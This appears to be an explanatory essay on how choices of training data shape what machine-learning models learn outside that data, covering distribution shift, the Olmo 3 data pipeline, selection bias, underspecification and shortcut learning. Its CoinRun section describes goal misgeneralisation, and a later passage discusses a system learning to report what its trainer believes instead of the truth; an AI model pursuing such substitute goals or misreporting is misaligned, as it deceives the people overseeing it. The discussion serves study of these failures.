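# How the selection of training data shapes what models learn beyond it

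## Training data, selection and what lies beyond the data

A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Engineers assemble a large collection of examples, called the training data, and an automatic procedure adjusts the system until its outputs fit them. People choose what goes into the collection, such as which websites to copy, which photographs to label and which answers to reward. They then use the system on inputs that nobody chose, some of which are unlike anything in the training data. The examples determine the right output only for the cases they cover, so for other inputs the output depends on whatever rule the system learned while fitting the examples.

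*Data selection* means any human choice about which examples a model sees, in what proportions and in what order. It includes throwing examples out and writing new ones. The *training distribution* is the resulting kinds of examples and their proportions.

### Fitting the examples

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. Given an input $x$, such as a photograph, it computes an output $f(x)$, and a loss function $\ell$ scores how far that output falls from the target $y$. Training searches for the weights with the lowest average loss over the $n$ examples. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) describes this as the standard approach, under the name of empirical risk minimisation. The quantity to make as small as possible is

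$$\frac{\ell(f(x_1), y_1) + \ell(f(x_2), y_2) + \dots + \ell(f(x_n), y_n)}{n}$$

The search takes a batch of examples, calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats with the next batch. Nothing in the formula refers to inputs outside the $n$ examples or to the reasons why an output is correct.

In a language model, $x$ is the text so far and $y$ is the next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) got the loss of a model with one billion weights down to 3.37, which is roughly equivalent to choosing among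 29 equally likely tokens.

To check that a network has done more than memorise, engineers measure its error on examples held out from training. A low error is good evidence that it will also do well on further examples of the same kind. This inference assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution, a condition that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls a "contract". When this condition fails, a model with a tiny error on the training domain can still go wrong. The new inputs may lie in a region that the training data never covered, the correct answers may follow a different rule there, or the model may have relied on a shortcut, a feature that predicted the answer only in the training data.

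*Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) has an upper bound that separates ordinary sampling error from the effect of a change in distribution. Suppose the training examples come from a distribution $P_S$ and the system then meets a distribution $P_T$. Under the paper's assumptions, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the fitted rule's error on $P_T$, measured against the best available rule there, is at most

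$$L \, d_W(P_S, P_T) + [J_S - J_T] + \frac{24}{\sqrt{n}}\,\mathcal{C} + 2M\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $d_W$ is the distance between the two distributions, and $L$ reflects how sensitive the loss is to a shift. $J_S$ and $J_T$ are the lowest losses that any available rule could reach on each distribution. The last two terms account for chance in which examples were drawn, where $\mathcal{C}$ is the richness of the set of candidate rules and $M$ is a constant. Only those two terms contain $n$, so four times as many examples would halve them and leave the rest unchanged. This is why more data of the same kind does not fix a shift. An upper bound does not prove that the error will be large, however, and models often perform well under a modest shift.

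A model can do well on new examples from the dataset it was trained on and much worse on other datasets. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models (trained them further) on just 128 examples from SNLI, a dataset for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The largest model they tested from Meta's open OPT family reached 96.1% accuracy on new SNLI examples and 86.0% on MNLI, another dataset for the same task. On PAWS, whose sentence pairs share most of their words, it scored 49.7%, about the same as random guessing.

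A good result on one unfamiliar test did not predict a good result on another. OLMo2 beat OPT by twenty points on PAWS but lost to it by sixteen on SciTail, a dataset of science questions. After Boglioni and colleagues removed the part of each score that accuracy on familiar tests could predict, the remaining correlations between unfamiliar tests were positive for some models and negative for others. These results come from one task and from models that are small by the standards of 2026, so the exact numbers may not hold elsewhere. Still, it seems hard to justify using a single figure to describe how well a model generalises.

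### The stages of a language model

Language models go through several rounds of training, and people make different choices in each. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is unusually well documented because its makers released the data along with the models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole training sequence. The post-training rows below refer to the version that reasons step by step before it answers.

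| Stage | Material in Olmo 3 | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | up to 5.9 trillion tokens | predict general text |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens | strengthen maths, code and question answering |
| Long-context extension | 50 or 100 billion tokens | handle long documents |
| Post-training: example answers | about 2.3 million examples | imitate worked solutions |
| Post-training: preferences | 200,000 pairs of answers | favour the better of two answers |
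| Post-training: reinforcement learning | about 100,000 prompts | produce answers that earn a reward |

*Pretraining* is the first and longest stage, and its text comes mostly from the web. The Olmo team started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Simple filters removed 84.6% of them by discarding spam and adult sites, pages of unsuitable length, and pages not in English. Deleting copies then reduced the collection to 9.7 billion documents.

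The team sorted these pages by topic and by "quality", which here meant how closely a page resembled instructions, plain-language explanations and chatbot conversations rather than ordinary web text. A small classifier scored each page, and the team removed low-scoring pages and included high-scoring ones several times. In one illustration from the paper, the bottom 40% is removed and the top 5% appears seven times. About one in eighty of the original web documents ended up in the final training run.

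To set the proportions of the training data, the Olmo 3 team trained many tiny models on different mixtures, fitted a formula that predicts test scores from the mixture, and picked the mixture with the best predicted scores. The choice of tests therefore indirectly shaped the choice of data. The web text in the chosen mixture leaned heavily towards science, mathematics and software. Ettinger and colleagues report that Olmo 3 improved on its predecessor in science, mathematics and code but slipped slightly in general knowledge, which they attribute to this emphasis.

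Filtering on this scale is common. DCLM-Baseline, a public dataset, keeps only 1 or 2% of the Common Crawl text it starts from. It is now less clear that such heavy filtering is always wise. Mohri and colleagues trained models on a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of the same sample. The smallest models did better on most of the filtered versions, but models with 330 million weights or more did better on the unfiltered text if they were trained long enough. Extending this result to all of Common Crawl requires a long extrapolation, to about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations. The study also measured prediction loss on broad collections of text, so it doesn't show how a model trained on unfiltered text would treat users. Still, the result suggests that a filter's value depends on the computing budget, whereas many people had thought of filtering as cleaning.

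*Midtraining* is a shorter stage of document training on more carefully chosen text. The term has no standard definition; *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically with specialised material mixed into general text. Mo, Shi and colleagues (2025) present the stage in *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* as a remedy for the diminishing returns of noisy text late in training. Developers save high-quality data for this stage and shrink the weight adjustments while the model trains on it.

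More than half of Olmo 3's midtraining tokens were synthetic text that other models wrote or rewrote for the purpose, such as maths problems, Python programs, flashcards based on Reddit threads and step-by-step reasoning. Midtraining added less than 2% to the token count, and the smaller Olmo model's average maths score rose from 23.5 to 59.8. We can't tell how much of the rise came from putting this material last, because the material also differed from the earlier data. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) points to limited evidence that order alone improves final performance when the test data match the training data.

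*Post-training* turns a text predictor into an assistant. The Olmo team gathered prompts, some of them from real chatbot conversations, and used other companies' models to generate most of the answers. They discarded programs that failed their tests, reasoning that broke off halfway, answers that mentioned other AI developers, and reasoning that reflected Chinese political values. The preference stage needed pairs of answers, so they took the better answer from a large model, Qwen 3 32B, and the worse one from a related model about fifty times smaller. No person compared the two answers, so the label records only which model wrote each one. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and people choose the prompts and the check that decides the reward.

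Other developers arrange the stage differently. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) trained separate expert models for areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to match their outputs. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 mentions public web text, private datasets, synthetic data, filtering, crowd workers who choose between answers, and post-training towards the values in a written constitution, but gives no proportions. Outsiders cannot trace such a model's behaviour back to a choice of data, so much of the detailed evidence comes from open models and small ones.

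### How far outside

*Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation* is how a model behaves on inputs unlike those in its training distribution. The term implies that training and use differ but, as *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, does not by itself identify what changed.

New inputs differ from the training data by degrees. The smallest difference is a new example of a familiar kind, such as another photograph of a type of object common in the training set. If it comes from the same random draw as the training set, it is not out-of-distribution (OOD) at all. A larger difference is a new combination of familiar parts, such as a red circle given to a network trained on red squares and blue circles. Researchers call success on such combinations compositional generalisation. The survey *State-of-the-art generalisation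 research in NLP* (2022) lists it as one of six types of generalisation and describes it as mathematically clear but hard to pin down in experiments. The largest difference is a new situation, where the input, the task or the stakes have no close counterpart in training.

The essay *Broadening the training set for alignment* compares training data to an island, using the example of a network that learns to recognise forks from images. A familiar fork at a held-out angle is on dry land, and a new fork of similar design is near the shore. If the training forks had three or five tines, a four-tined fork is in a lake, with training examples on both sides of it. If they had three to five, a six-tined fork is in a bay, because it is ordinary in material, shape and lighting but outside the range in one important respect, its number of tines. A two-tined wooden fork seen from below through a glass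 table is out at sea. The essay also places running the world out at sea for a model trained as a chatbot.

The map is an intuition rather than a measurement, because its distances are the ones a person would draw. For a network that encodes the number of tines, an object with four tines lies between objects with three and five, but for a network that matches silhouettes, it may not. How far an input lies from the training data therefore depends partly on the rule the network learned, which is usually what researchers want to find out.

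### When the data are most of the web

Anyone can check whether a test image is new when the training set is a few thousand photographs, but not when a model is pretrained on much of the web. *Contextures* (2025) argues that a test sample is very unlikely to have no counterpart at all in so large a set, and that the realistic change is that kinds of input that are rare in pretraining become common in use.

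Developers try to keep test questions out of training data. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) removed every document that shared a run of thirteen words or word pieces with a test item, 2.3 million documents in all. This method catches copied wording but mostly misses reworded versions of the same problem. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its pretraining data for such versions. It found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for about 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. Matching runs of thirteen would have removed 6.1% of the CodeForces equivalents and 0.1% of the MBPP ones.

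Near-copies of some test questions in the training data can also raise a model's score on questions that have no near-copies there. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the puzzles in MuSR, a reasoning test, and accuracy rose by about twenty points on both halves. Training on superficially similar text that was not equivalent barely changed the score. Accuracy did not improve on a related test, TrueDetective, but this is a weak comparison because the model was near chance on it from the start. A model's success on a question missing from its training data can therefore come largely from similar questions that are in the data.

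Conversely, similar material can be in the training data without the model having learned it well. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, using an image model pretrained on some 400 million captioned pictures. They used DomainBed, a group of five image collections for testing generalisation across domains such as sketches, product photos and wildlife camera images. A model is fine-tuned on several domains and then tested on one that was left out of fine-tuning.

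The presence of similar-looking pictures in the pretraining data was a fairly weak predictor of accuracy. A better predictor was how closely the pretrained model, before any fine-tuning, matched the picture to the text of its correct label. The team used this score to split the test images into "in-pretraining" and "out-of-pretraining" sets, after dropping the lowest scores, where many labels were wrong, and the highest, where the label often appeared as writing in the picture. The names are a little misleading, because an "out-of-pretraining" image is one that the pretrained model matched poorly to its label, whether or not the pretraining data contained anything like it.

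| Average accuracy (%) | In-pretraining | Out-of-pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, no fine-tuning | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on other domains | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| Best single method (CLIPood) | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| Fine-tuning that includes the test domain | 91.0 | 75.8 |

Some of the drop from left to right occurs because the images are harder, since even a model trained on the test domain loses fifteen points, but the best single method loses almost twenty-eight. The wildlife photographs account for much of the remaining gap, but not all of it. On the other four collections, CLIPood trails the model trained on the test domain by 0.4 points on in-pretraining images and by 7.6 points on out-of-pretraining images. Ordinary fine-tuning barely changed accuracy on the out-of-pretraining images. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly exploit what the model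 learned in pretraining and learn little that is new and general from the fine-tuning examples.

That result comes from one type of model on one family of tests, and the team chose the cut-off by eye. It still shows why, after pretraining, "outside the data" can mean either absent from the collection or present but poorly learned, and why a test score is seldom enough to tell which.

Three questions remain about any choice of training data. The first is which rule a network learns from its examples, since several rules usually fit them equally well (underspecification) and learners tend to prefer some rules over others (inductive bias). The second is whether the network learns the rule that the people who chose the examples intended. The third is how much early training limits what later training can teach.

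## How selection creates unintended patterns

Selecting training data can create patterns that do not exist in the world. If two features both affect whether an item gets into a collection, they can become linked inside the collection even if they are unrelated outside it. A model trained on the collection will tend to learn this link along with the real ones.

Selection can make two unrelated traits look related, an effect statisticians call collider bias. Joseph Berkson, a physician and statistician at the Mayo Clinic, described it in the 1940s. *Why entanglement?* (2022) gives a simplified version of his example, in which everyone on a hospital ward has symptoms from one of two rare viruses. A patient who does not have virus A almost certainly has virus B, so someone who studied only the ward might think that avoiding one virus leads to catching the other. *W as the Edge of a Wedge* (2024)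 gives the example of a college that admits students for either academic or athletic excellence. Among its students, the two talents seem to exclude each other, although they may be unrelated in the population.

### The arithmetic of selection

Let $x$ be an input and $y$ its correct answer, and let "selected" mean that the item ended up in the training data. Bayes' rule gives

$$p(y \mid x, \text{selected}) = p(y \mid x)\,\frac{p(\text{selected} \mid x, y)}{p(\text{selected} \mid x)}$$

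The left side is how often the answer $y$ goes with the input $x$ in the training data, and a model that fits the data well will approach it. $p(y \mid x)$ is how often they go together in the world. The two differ when, among items with the same input, some answers are more likely to be selected than others. Otherwise, the fraction is 1 and the two are equal.

Suppose that traits A and B are independent and that each is present in half of all items. The four possible combinations are then equally common. A collector keeps an item if it has at least one of the traits:

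| | B present | B absent |
|---|---|---|
| A present | kept | kept |
| A absent | kept | discarded |

Half of the kept items with A also have B, as in the world. But every kept item without A has B, because the collector threw the others away. The formula gives the same result. In the world, half of the items without A have B. The collector keeps all of these and none of the rest, which is half of the items without A, so the probability of B among kept items without A is 1/2 × 1 ÷ 1/2 = 1.

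A model trained to predict B from A will therefore learn that B is always present when A is absent. This rule always holds in the collection but only half the time in the world. A held-out test set from the same collection would not expose the error, because its items were selected in the same way. Collecting more items that way would not help either.

Engineers can sometimes correct these patterns. *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (Cortes, Mohri and colleagues, 2008) analyses the usual method, which gives each training item a weight of $p(\text{selected}) / p(\text{selected} \mid x, y)$, so that kinds of items that are less likely to be selected count for more. If the collector had kept one in ten of the items with neither trait, B would be present in about 91% of the kept items without A, and counting each "neither" item ten times would bring this back to 50%. In the original example,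 the collector kept no "neither" items, so there are none to reweight. Cortes and colleagues therefore assume that every kind of item has some chance of being selected. In practice, engineers also have to estimate the weights. This is easier when selection depends only on the input, because they can then compare the training inputs with a large unlabelled sample.

Real selection is rarely as explicit as the collector's rule. *Latent Adversarial Debiasing* (2020) points out that every photograph someone decides not to take is a rejected item. In a policing example from *Consistent Range Approximation for Fair Predictive Modeling* (2022), whether a person appears in the data depends on how heavily officers patrol the neighbourhood and on the person's sociocultural traits. As a result, race predicts an outcome in the data but not in the population. Selection can also hide a real link, as *Bell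 Correlations and Selection Bias* (2026) notes. If academic and athletic talent did go together slightly in the population, the college's admissions rule could cancel the link among its students.

The formula also applies to the filters that developers use on web text. A quality filter scores the whole page, including both the next token $y$ and the text before it, so two pages with the same opening can have different chances of selection because they continue differently. When the Olmo 3 team favoured pages that resembled instructions and chatbot conversations, they changed the mix of topics and probably also how a given opening tends to continue, which was partly intended. However, a filter that adds up several merits and keeps pages above a threshold works much like the college's admissions office, and could create correlations in the selected pages between merits that are unrelated on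 the web.

McMilin (2022), in *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks*, looked for a link of this kind in finished language models. Whether a person gets written about in a source such as Wikipedia has plausibly depended on gender, more so in the past than now. Dates and gender could therefore be linked in the text even though there have always been similar numbers of men and women. McMilin gave models sentences such as "In 1953, [blank] was a teenager", varied the year, and measured the probability of each pronoun. In models ranging from BERT, an early Google model, to GPT-4 Turbo, later years generally made a female pronoun more likely, as did the names of countries that rank higher for gender equality. A thousandfold difference in model size had little effect on the strength of the link, while post-training had more.

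The link appeared mainly when the sentence left the answer unclear. If the sentence made clear that the pronoun referred to a woman, changing the year barely affected the model's choice. McMilin could not inspect most of the models' training data, so the claim that selection caused the link remains a hypothesis. Still, the result suggests that a model can learn an unwanted pattern that has no visible effect until an input lacks clearer evidence for the answer.

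### When several rules fit

The collector's data contain a misleading pattern, and any model that fits them well will reproduce it. Data can also be ambiguous, so that several rules, including the intended one, fit equally well. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020), the standard account of this problem, defines a training procedure as underspecified if it can return many different models that perform equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. These models may behave very differently on other data, and the procedure has no way to select the right one.

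One of their examples is a simple model of an epidemic. The number of infected people $I$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\,\frac{S}{N}\,I - \frac{I}{D}$$

where $\beta$ is the transmission rate, $D$ is how many days a person stays infectious, and $S$ is the number of people in a population of $N$ who can still catch the disease. Early on, almost everyone can catch it, so $S/N$ is close to 1 and infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$. The early case numbers reveal this difference but not $\beta$ or $D$ separately. For example, $\beta = 0.4$ with $D = 5$ and $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ both give a growth rate of 0.2 a day. Yet about 15% of the population is infected at the peak in one case and about 30% in the other. More precise counts from the first weeks would hardly help a forecaster choose between them. A study of how long patients stay infectious would.

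D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in large networks. They trained an image classifier, ResNet-50, fifty times on the same photographs, changing only the *seed*, the random number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. Accuracy on ordinary test photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A run's accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on the distorted ones. The spread was smaller for some distortions, such as changes in brightness, where the standard deviation was 0.3 points. Pretraining on a much larger image collection raised accuracy but did not remove the problem.

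D'Amour and colleagues also trained BERT five times with different random seeds and fine-tuned each copy twenty times to judge how similar two sentences are. The hundred models had similar test scores, between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then checked how strongly each model associated professions with women or men, and how closely these associations followed US employment figures. The correlation ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7. Some models therefore relied on gender stereotypes far more than others, and the normal test scores barely indicated which ones did.

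D'Amour and colleagues distinguish between shortcuts caused by a misleading pattern in the data and shortcuts caused by ambiguity. They describe a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The ink reflects a doctor's judgement, which may use information missing from the photograph. The most accurate model on the training distribution therefore has to use the ink, and retraining with another seed would not help. BERT's gender stereotypes came from ambiguity, so an engineer could have picked a better model from the hundred with little loss of accuracy, but only by testing for stereotypes.

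Engineers can sometimes tell the two cases apart by training several times and checking whether the models agree. Disagreement is good evidence of underspecification, but agreement doesn't rule it out, because a learner's inductive bias can lead every run to the same unintended rule even when the data allow a better one.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example of such agreement comes from a video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network to play CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The network received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing otherwise. In all 100,000 computer-generated training levels, the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall.

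The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The reward was correct throughout, but "get the coin" and "go right" had earned exactly the same reward in training, and the agent had learned something close to "go right". Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them towards the wrong goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the example to explain how an AI system can learn the wrong lesson from its training.

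The agent did not ignore the coin completely, since it missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that could not see coins would have. To test whether it was heading for the wall or simply going right, the researchers made the wall passable. The agent went straight through in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall, whether or not a coin was there. Two parts of the same network had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin from the same experience.

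When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at going for the coin in the test levels, and moving the coin in more levels helped further. The original 100,000 training levels already varied widely in their platforms, gaps and enemies, which is why the agent's skills carried over so well. But the coin was at the end of every level, so that variety didn't help the agent learn the goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which scattering the training coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

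Later work suggests that a few counterexamples will not always fix the problem. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three maze games in which a mouse could learn a substitute goal, such as going to the corner where the cheese usually is. They varied the share of training levels in which the intended and substitute goals required different behaviour, testing values from zero to 10%, as well as 100%. Ordinary training produced the intended behaviour with a share of about 1% in one game, but needed about 10% in the other two.

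They also proved that training can fail to correct a wrong goal when counterexamples are rare. Suppose the best possible score on any level is 1 and the worst is 0, and a share $\alpha$ of the training levels distinguishes the intended goal from the substitute. An agent that follows the substitute goal everywhere loses at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing on the rest, so its average score is at most $\alpha$ below the best possible. Real training stops at some distance $\varepsilon$ from the best possible score. If $\alpha$ is no larger than $\varepsilon$, an agent with entirely the wrong goal can count as fully trained. The proof shows only that this can happen, because which goal the agent learns depends on its inductive bias.

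One remedy is to search for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable score, a shortfall called regret, instead of sampling levels at random. An agent that heads for the corner has high regret wherever the cheese is elsewhere, so training concentrates on those levels. In the corner game, every version of this method that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried worked when only 1% of the original levels separated the goals. The strongest version worked in all three games at every non-zero share they tested, down to one level in 100,000, but it needed the best achievable score on each level, which is rarely available outside such simple games. In the most complex game, one version that had to estimate this score did worse than ordinary training. The method also requires a correct reward for the unusual levels and a way to find or build them.

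That last condition may be the hardest to meet for more capable systems. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers an engineer who trains a system to answer questions, using labels that are always correct. The system could learn to give the correct answer or the answer the engineer would give, and both rules fit the training data perfectly. Only a correct label on a question the engineer would get wrong could distinguish them, and the engineer cannot knowingly write one. One way to think about emergent misalignment is that fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples may leave a similar ambiguity, between a bad habit in one task and a bad character in general.

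### Sentence patterns in language models

Language models also learn shortcuts, some of which are hard for a reader to spot. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) studied whether models use the grammatical pattern of a question as a clue to its topic. In its opening example, a model that has learned to connect the pattern of "Where is Paris located?" with countries may still answer "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same parts of speech in the same order but means nothing.

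To test this in a controlled setting, the researchers took Wikipedia facts about places, people, organisations and creative works, and wrote each kind of fact in its own grammatical pattern. They kept the wording neutral, as in "X is generally associated with Y", so that only the pattern indicated the topic. They fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2 on about 21,600 of these examples, then tested the models on facts written in their usual pattern and in a pattern borrowed from another topic.

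| Accuracy | Usual pattern | Borrowed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| 7 billion weights | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| 13 billion weights | 0.94 | 0.40 |

The larger models were no less affected. When key words were replaced with their opposites in the usual grammatical pattern, all three models still gave the original answer at least 90% of the time, even though the sentence now meant something else. When random words filled the same pattern, the models gave the original answer to only 13% to 24% of the prompts. The nonsense question about Paris is therefore an extreme case, and the models needed more than a grammatical pattern alone.

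The evidence is weaker for models that Shaib and colleagues did not train for the purpose. On prompts reworded with synonyms, OLMo-2's score for judging the sentiment of tweets fell from 0.85 to 0.48 when the prompts used a borrowed pattern. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick showed no drop in the same comparison, although its answers changed on prompts with opposite or random words. Shaib and colleagues interpret these results, and similar ones for GPT-4o, as signs of the same shortcut. That seems plausible for OLMo-2 but less certain for the others, since nobody outside the companies knows how often each pattern occurred with each topic in those models' training data. Experiments on grammar show more clearly how a network chooses between rules, because researchers control every training sentence.

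### What average scores hide

There is a serious argument that shortcuts are rare in practice, or at least do little harm. Researchers have tested large numbers of models on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) data, and the models that do better on the first usually do better on the second, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". A shortcut should have the opposite effect, because it raises accuracy where it holds and lowers accuracy where it fails. If shortcuts were common, the models with the best in-distribution scores should often have the worst OOD scores, but they usually don't.

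Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reply in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that this pattern often results from averaging. They trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which out-of-distribution examples each model got right. They then searched for large groups of examples on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse. To guard against chance findings, they used some models for the search and others to measure the correlation.

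The clearest case was a set of chest X-rays from a hospital system that the models had not trained on. The models had to determine whether each X-ray showed any abnormality. Over all 71,433 images, the correlation between the models' accuracy on familiar data and their accuracy on these X-rays was 0.86. On a subset of 55,000 images, it was −0.60. For the overall trend to be positive, accuracy on the remaining 23% of images must have risen more than 3.3 times as steeply as accuracy on the subset fell. The table shows the largest subset in each collection with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

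| OOD test collection | Examples | Largest such subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumour slides, one hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Everyday objects | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tumour slides, another hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife camera photographs | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Sketches of objects | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

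Anyone who searches through enough subsets may be bound to find one with a negative correlation. Salaudeen and colleagues ran checks that reduce much of this worry. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the search had not simply picked out difficult images. The negative correlation also survived, in a weaker form, when the search used one family of network designs and the measurement used another. However, they tested the subsets on new models but not on new images. A negative correlation is also not proof of a shortcut. For example, if doctors at the new hospital labelled some conditions differently, a model that had learned the old conventions better would do worse there. The sketches also show that the effect can be small.

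The argument from accuracy on the line therefore holds for averages. If an engineer cares only about overall accuracy on a modest shift, the model with better accuracy on familiar data is usually the better choice. But a hospital that sees many patients with one condition needs to know how accurate the model is for those patients, which can move in the opposite direction from the average. In the X-ray subset, 68% of patients had certain conditions of the lining around the lungs, compared with 61% in the full set.

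D'Amour and colleagues' results are also compatible with accuracy on the line, the pattern in which models that are more accurate on familiar data are also more accurate on unfamiliar data. That pattern comes from comparing models whose accuracy on familiar data varies widely. D'Amour and colleagues' fifty image classifiers all had nearly the same accuracy on familiar data, so it could predict little about how they differed on unfamiliar data.

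Using several OOD tests instead of one helps, but Boglioni and colleagues found that a good result on one is a poor guide to results on the others. After they controlled for accuracy on familiar data, agreement between tests was no stronger in larger models than in smaller ones. They measured this agreement across points within a training run, so it does not show that rankings of finished models would be equally unstable. Still, every model did poorly on at least one dataset, although each dataset had at least one model that did well on it. Treating a pass on one test as evidence that a model has learned the intended rule is therefore risky. A test built to catch one shortcut, such as judging two sentences by the words they share, may miss a model that relies on another.

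## What decides which rule a network learns

When several rules fit the training data equally well, something other than the loss must determine which one the network learns. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes how large networks can fit every training example even when the labels are pure noise. A network that can memorise noise could also memorise real examples and give arbitrary answers to everything else, but in practice networks usually do much better than that on new inputs.

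The usual explanation is *simplicity bias*, an inductive bias towards simple rules. It would explain the CoinRun agent's behavior if "go right" is simpler for a network than "get the coin". But the explanation is circular unless "simple" has a definition that doesn't depend on what the network learned.

### The cost of a complicated rule

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory provides such a definition. It measures how precise a network's weights must be for the network to follow the rule.

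Levine illustrates the idea with very small models. Suppose a model has one weight, $w$, and its loss above the minimum is $w^2$. The values of $w$ with a loss below some tolerance $\varepsilon$ form an interval of length $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so a tolerance a hundred times stricter makes the interval ten times shorter. With two weights and a loss of $a^2 + b^2$, the region within the tolerance is a disc, and its area shrinks a hundredfold. But if the loss is $a^2b^2$, then $a$ can take any value as long as $b$ is close enough to zero, and vice versa. The region is then a cross whose area shrinks by somewhat less than a factor of ten, so the second weight adds no complexity.

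In general, the acceptable region shrinks roughly in proportion to $\varepsilon^\lambda$. The exponent $\lambda$, called the learning coefficient, is the measure of complexity. It is 1/2 for the single weight, 1 for the disc and 1/2 for the cross. In classical statistics, $\lambda$ is always half the number of weights. It is lower in neural networks, where many settings of the weights compute the same function.

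The theory describes Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner never settles on one setting of the weights. It begins with some probability on every setting and, as examples arrive, moves probability towards the settings that predicted them well. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, use the theory to compare two competing solutions. After $n$ examples, the probability of each solution is proportional to $e^{-\text{cost}}$, where approximately

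$$\text{cost} = n \cdot \text{loss} + \lambda \log n$$

Here the loss is the average per example and the logarithm is natural. The second term appears because the region shrinks as $n$ grows. With $n$ examples, the learner can distinguish settings whose average losses differ by about $1/n$, so the settings that still count as part of the solution have only about $n^{-\lambda}$ of the starting probability.

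For example, suppose a simple rule has $\lambda = 10$ and a complex one has $\lambda = 50$, and the simple rule's loss is 0.02 higher per example. The learner favours the simple rule as long as $0.02\,n$ is less than $40 \log n$.

| Examples | Extra loss of the simple rule | Extra complexity cost of the complex rule | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 276 | simple |
| 10,000 | 200 | 368 | simple |
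| 19,800 | 396 | 396 | neither |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 461 | complex |

The simple rule therefore remains more probable until about 19,800 examples, even though it fits the data worse throughout. The preference is very strong on either side of that point. At 10,000 examples, the rules' log probabilities differ by 168, so the simple rule is more probable by a factor of $e^{168}$.

Data selection affects which rule the network learns by changing the difference in loss. Suppose the two rules agree on 99% of the examples, and on each of the rest the simple rule's loss is 2 higher than the other rule's, which gives the difference of 0.02. If a filter removes 90% of the examples where the rules disagree, the difference falls to about 0.002 and the tie moves to about 248,000 examples. The tie then comes after about 250 examples where the rules disagree, compared with roughly 200 in the original data.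 On this account, the number of such examples matters more than their share, provided that the filter leaves both values of $\lambda$ unchanged. That is a strong assumption, since $\lambda$ depends on the data as well as on the network. If the data never distinguish the rules, the simple rule stays ahead however many examples there are.

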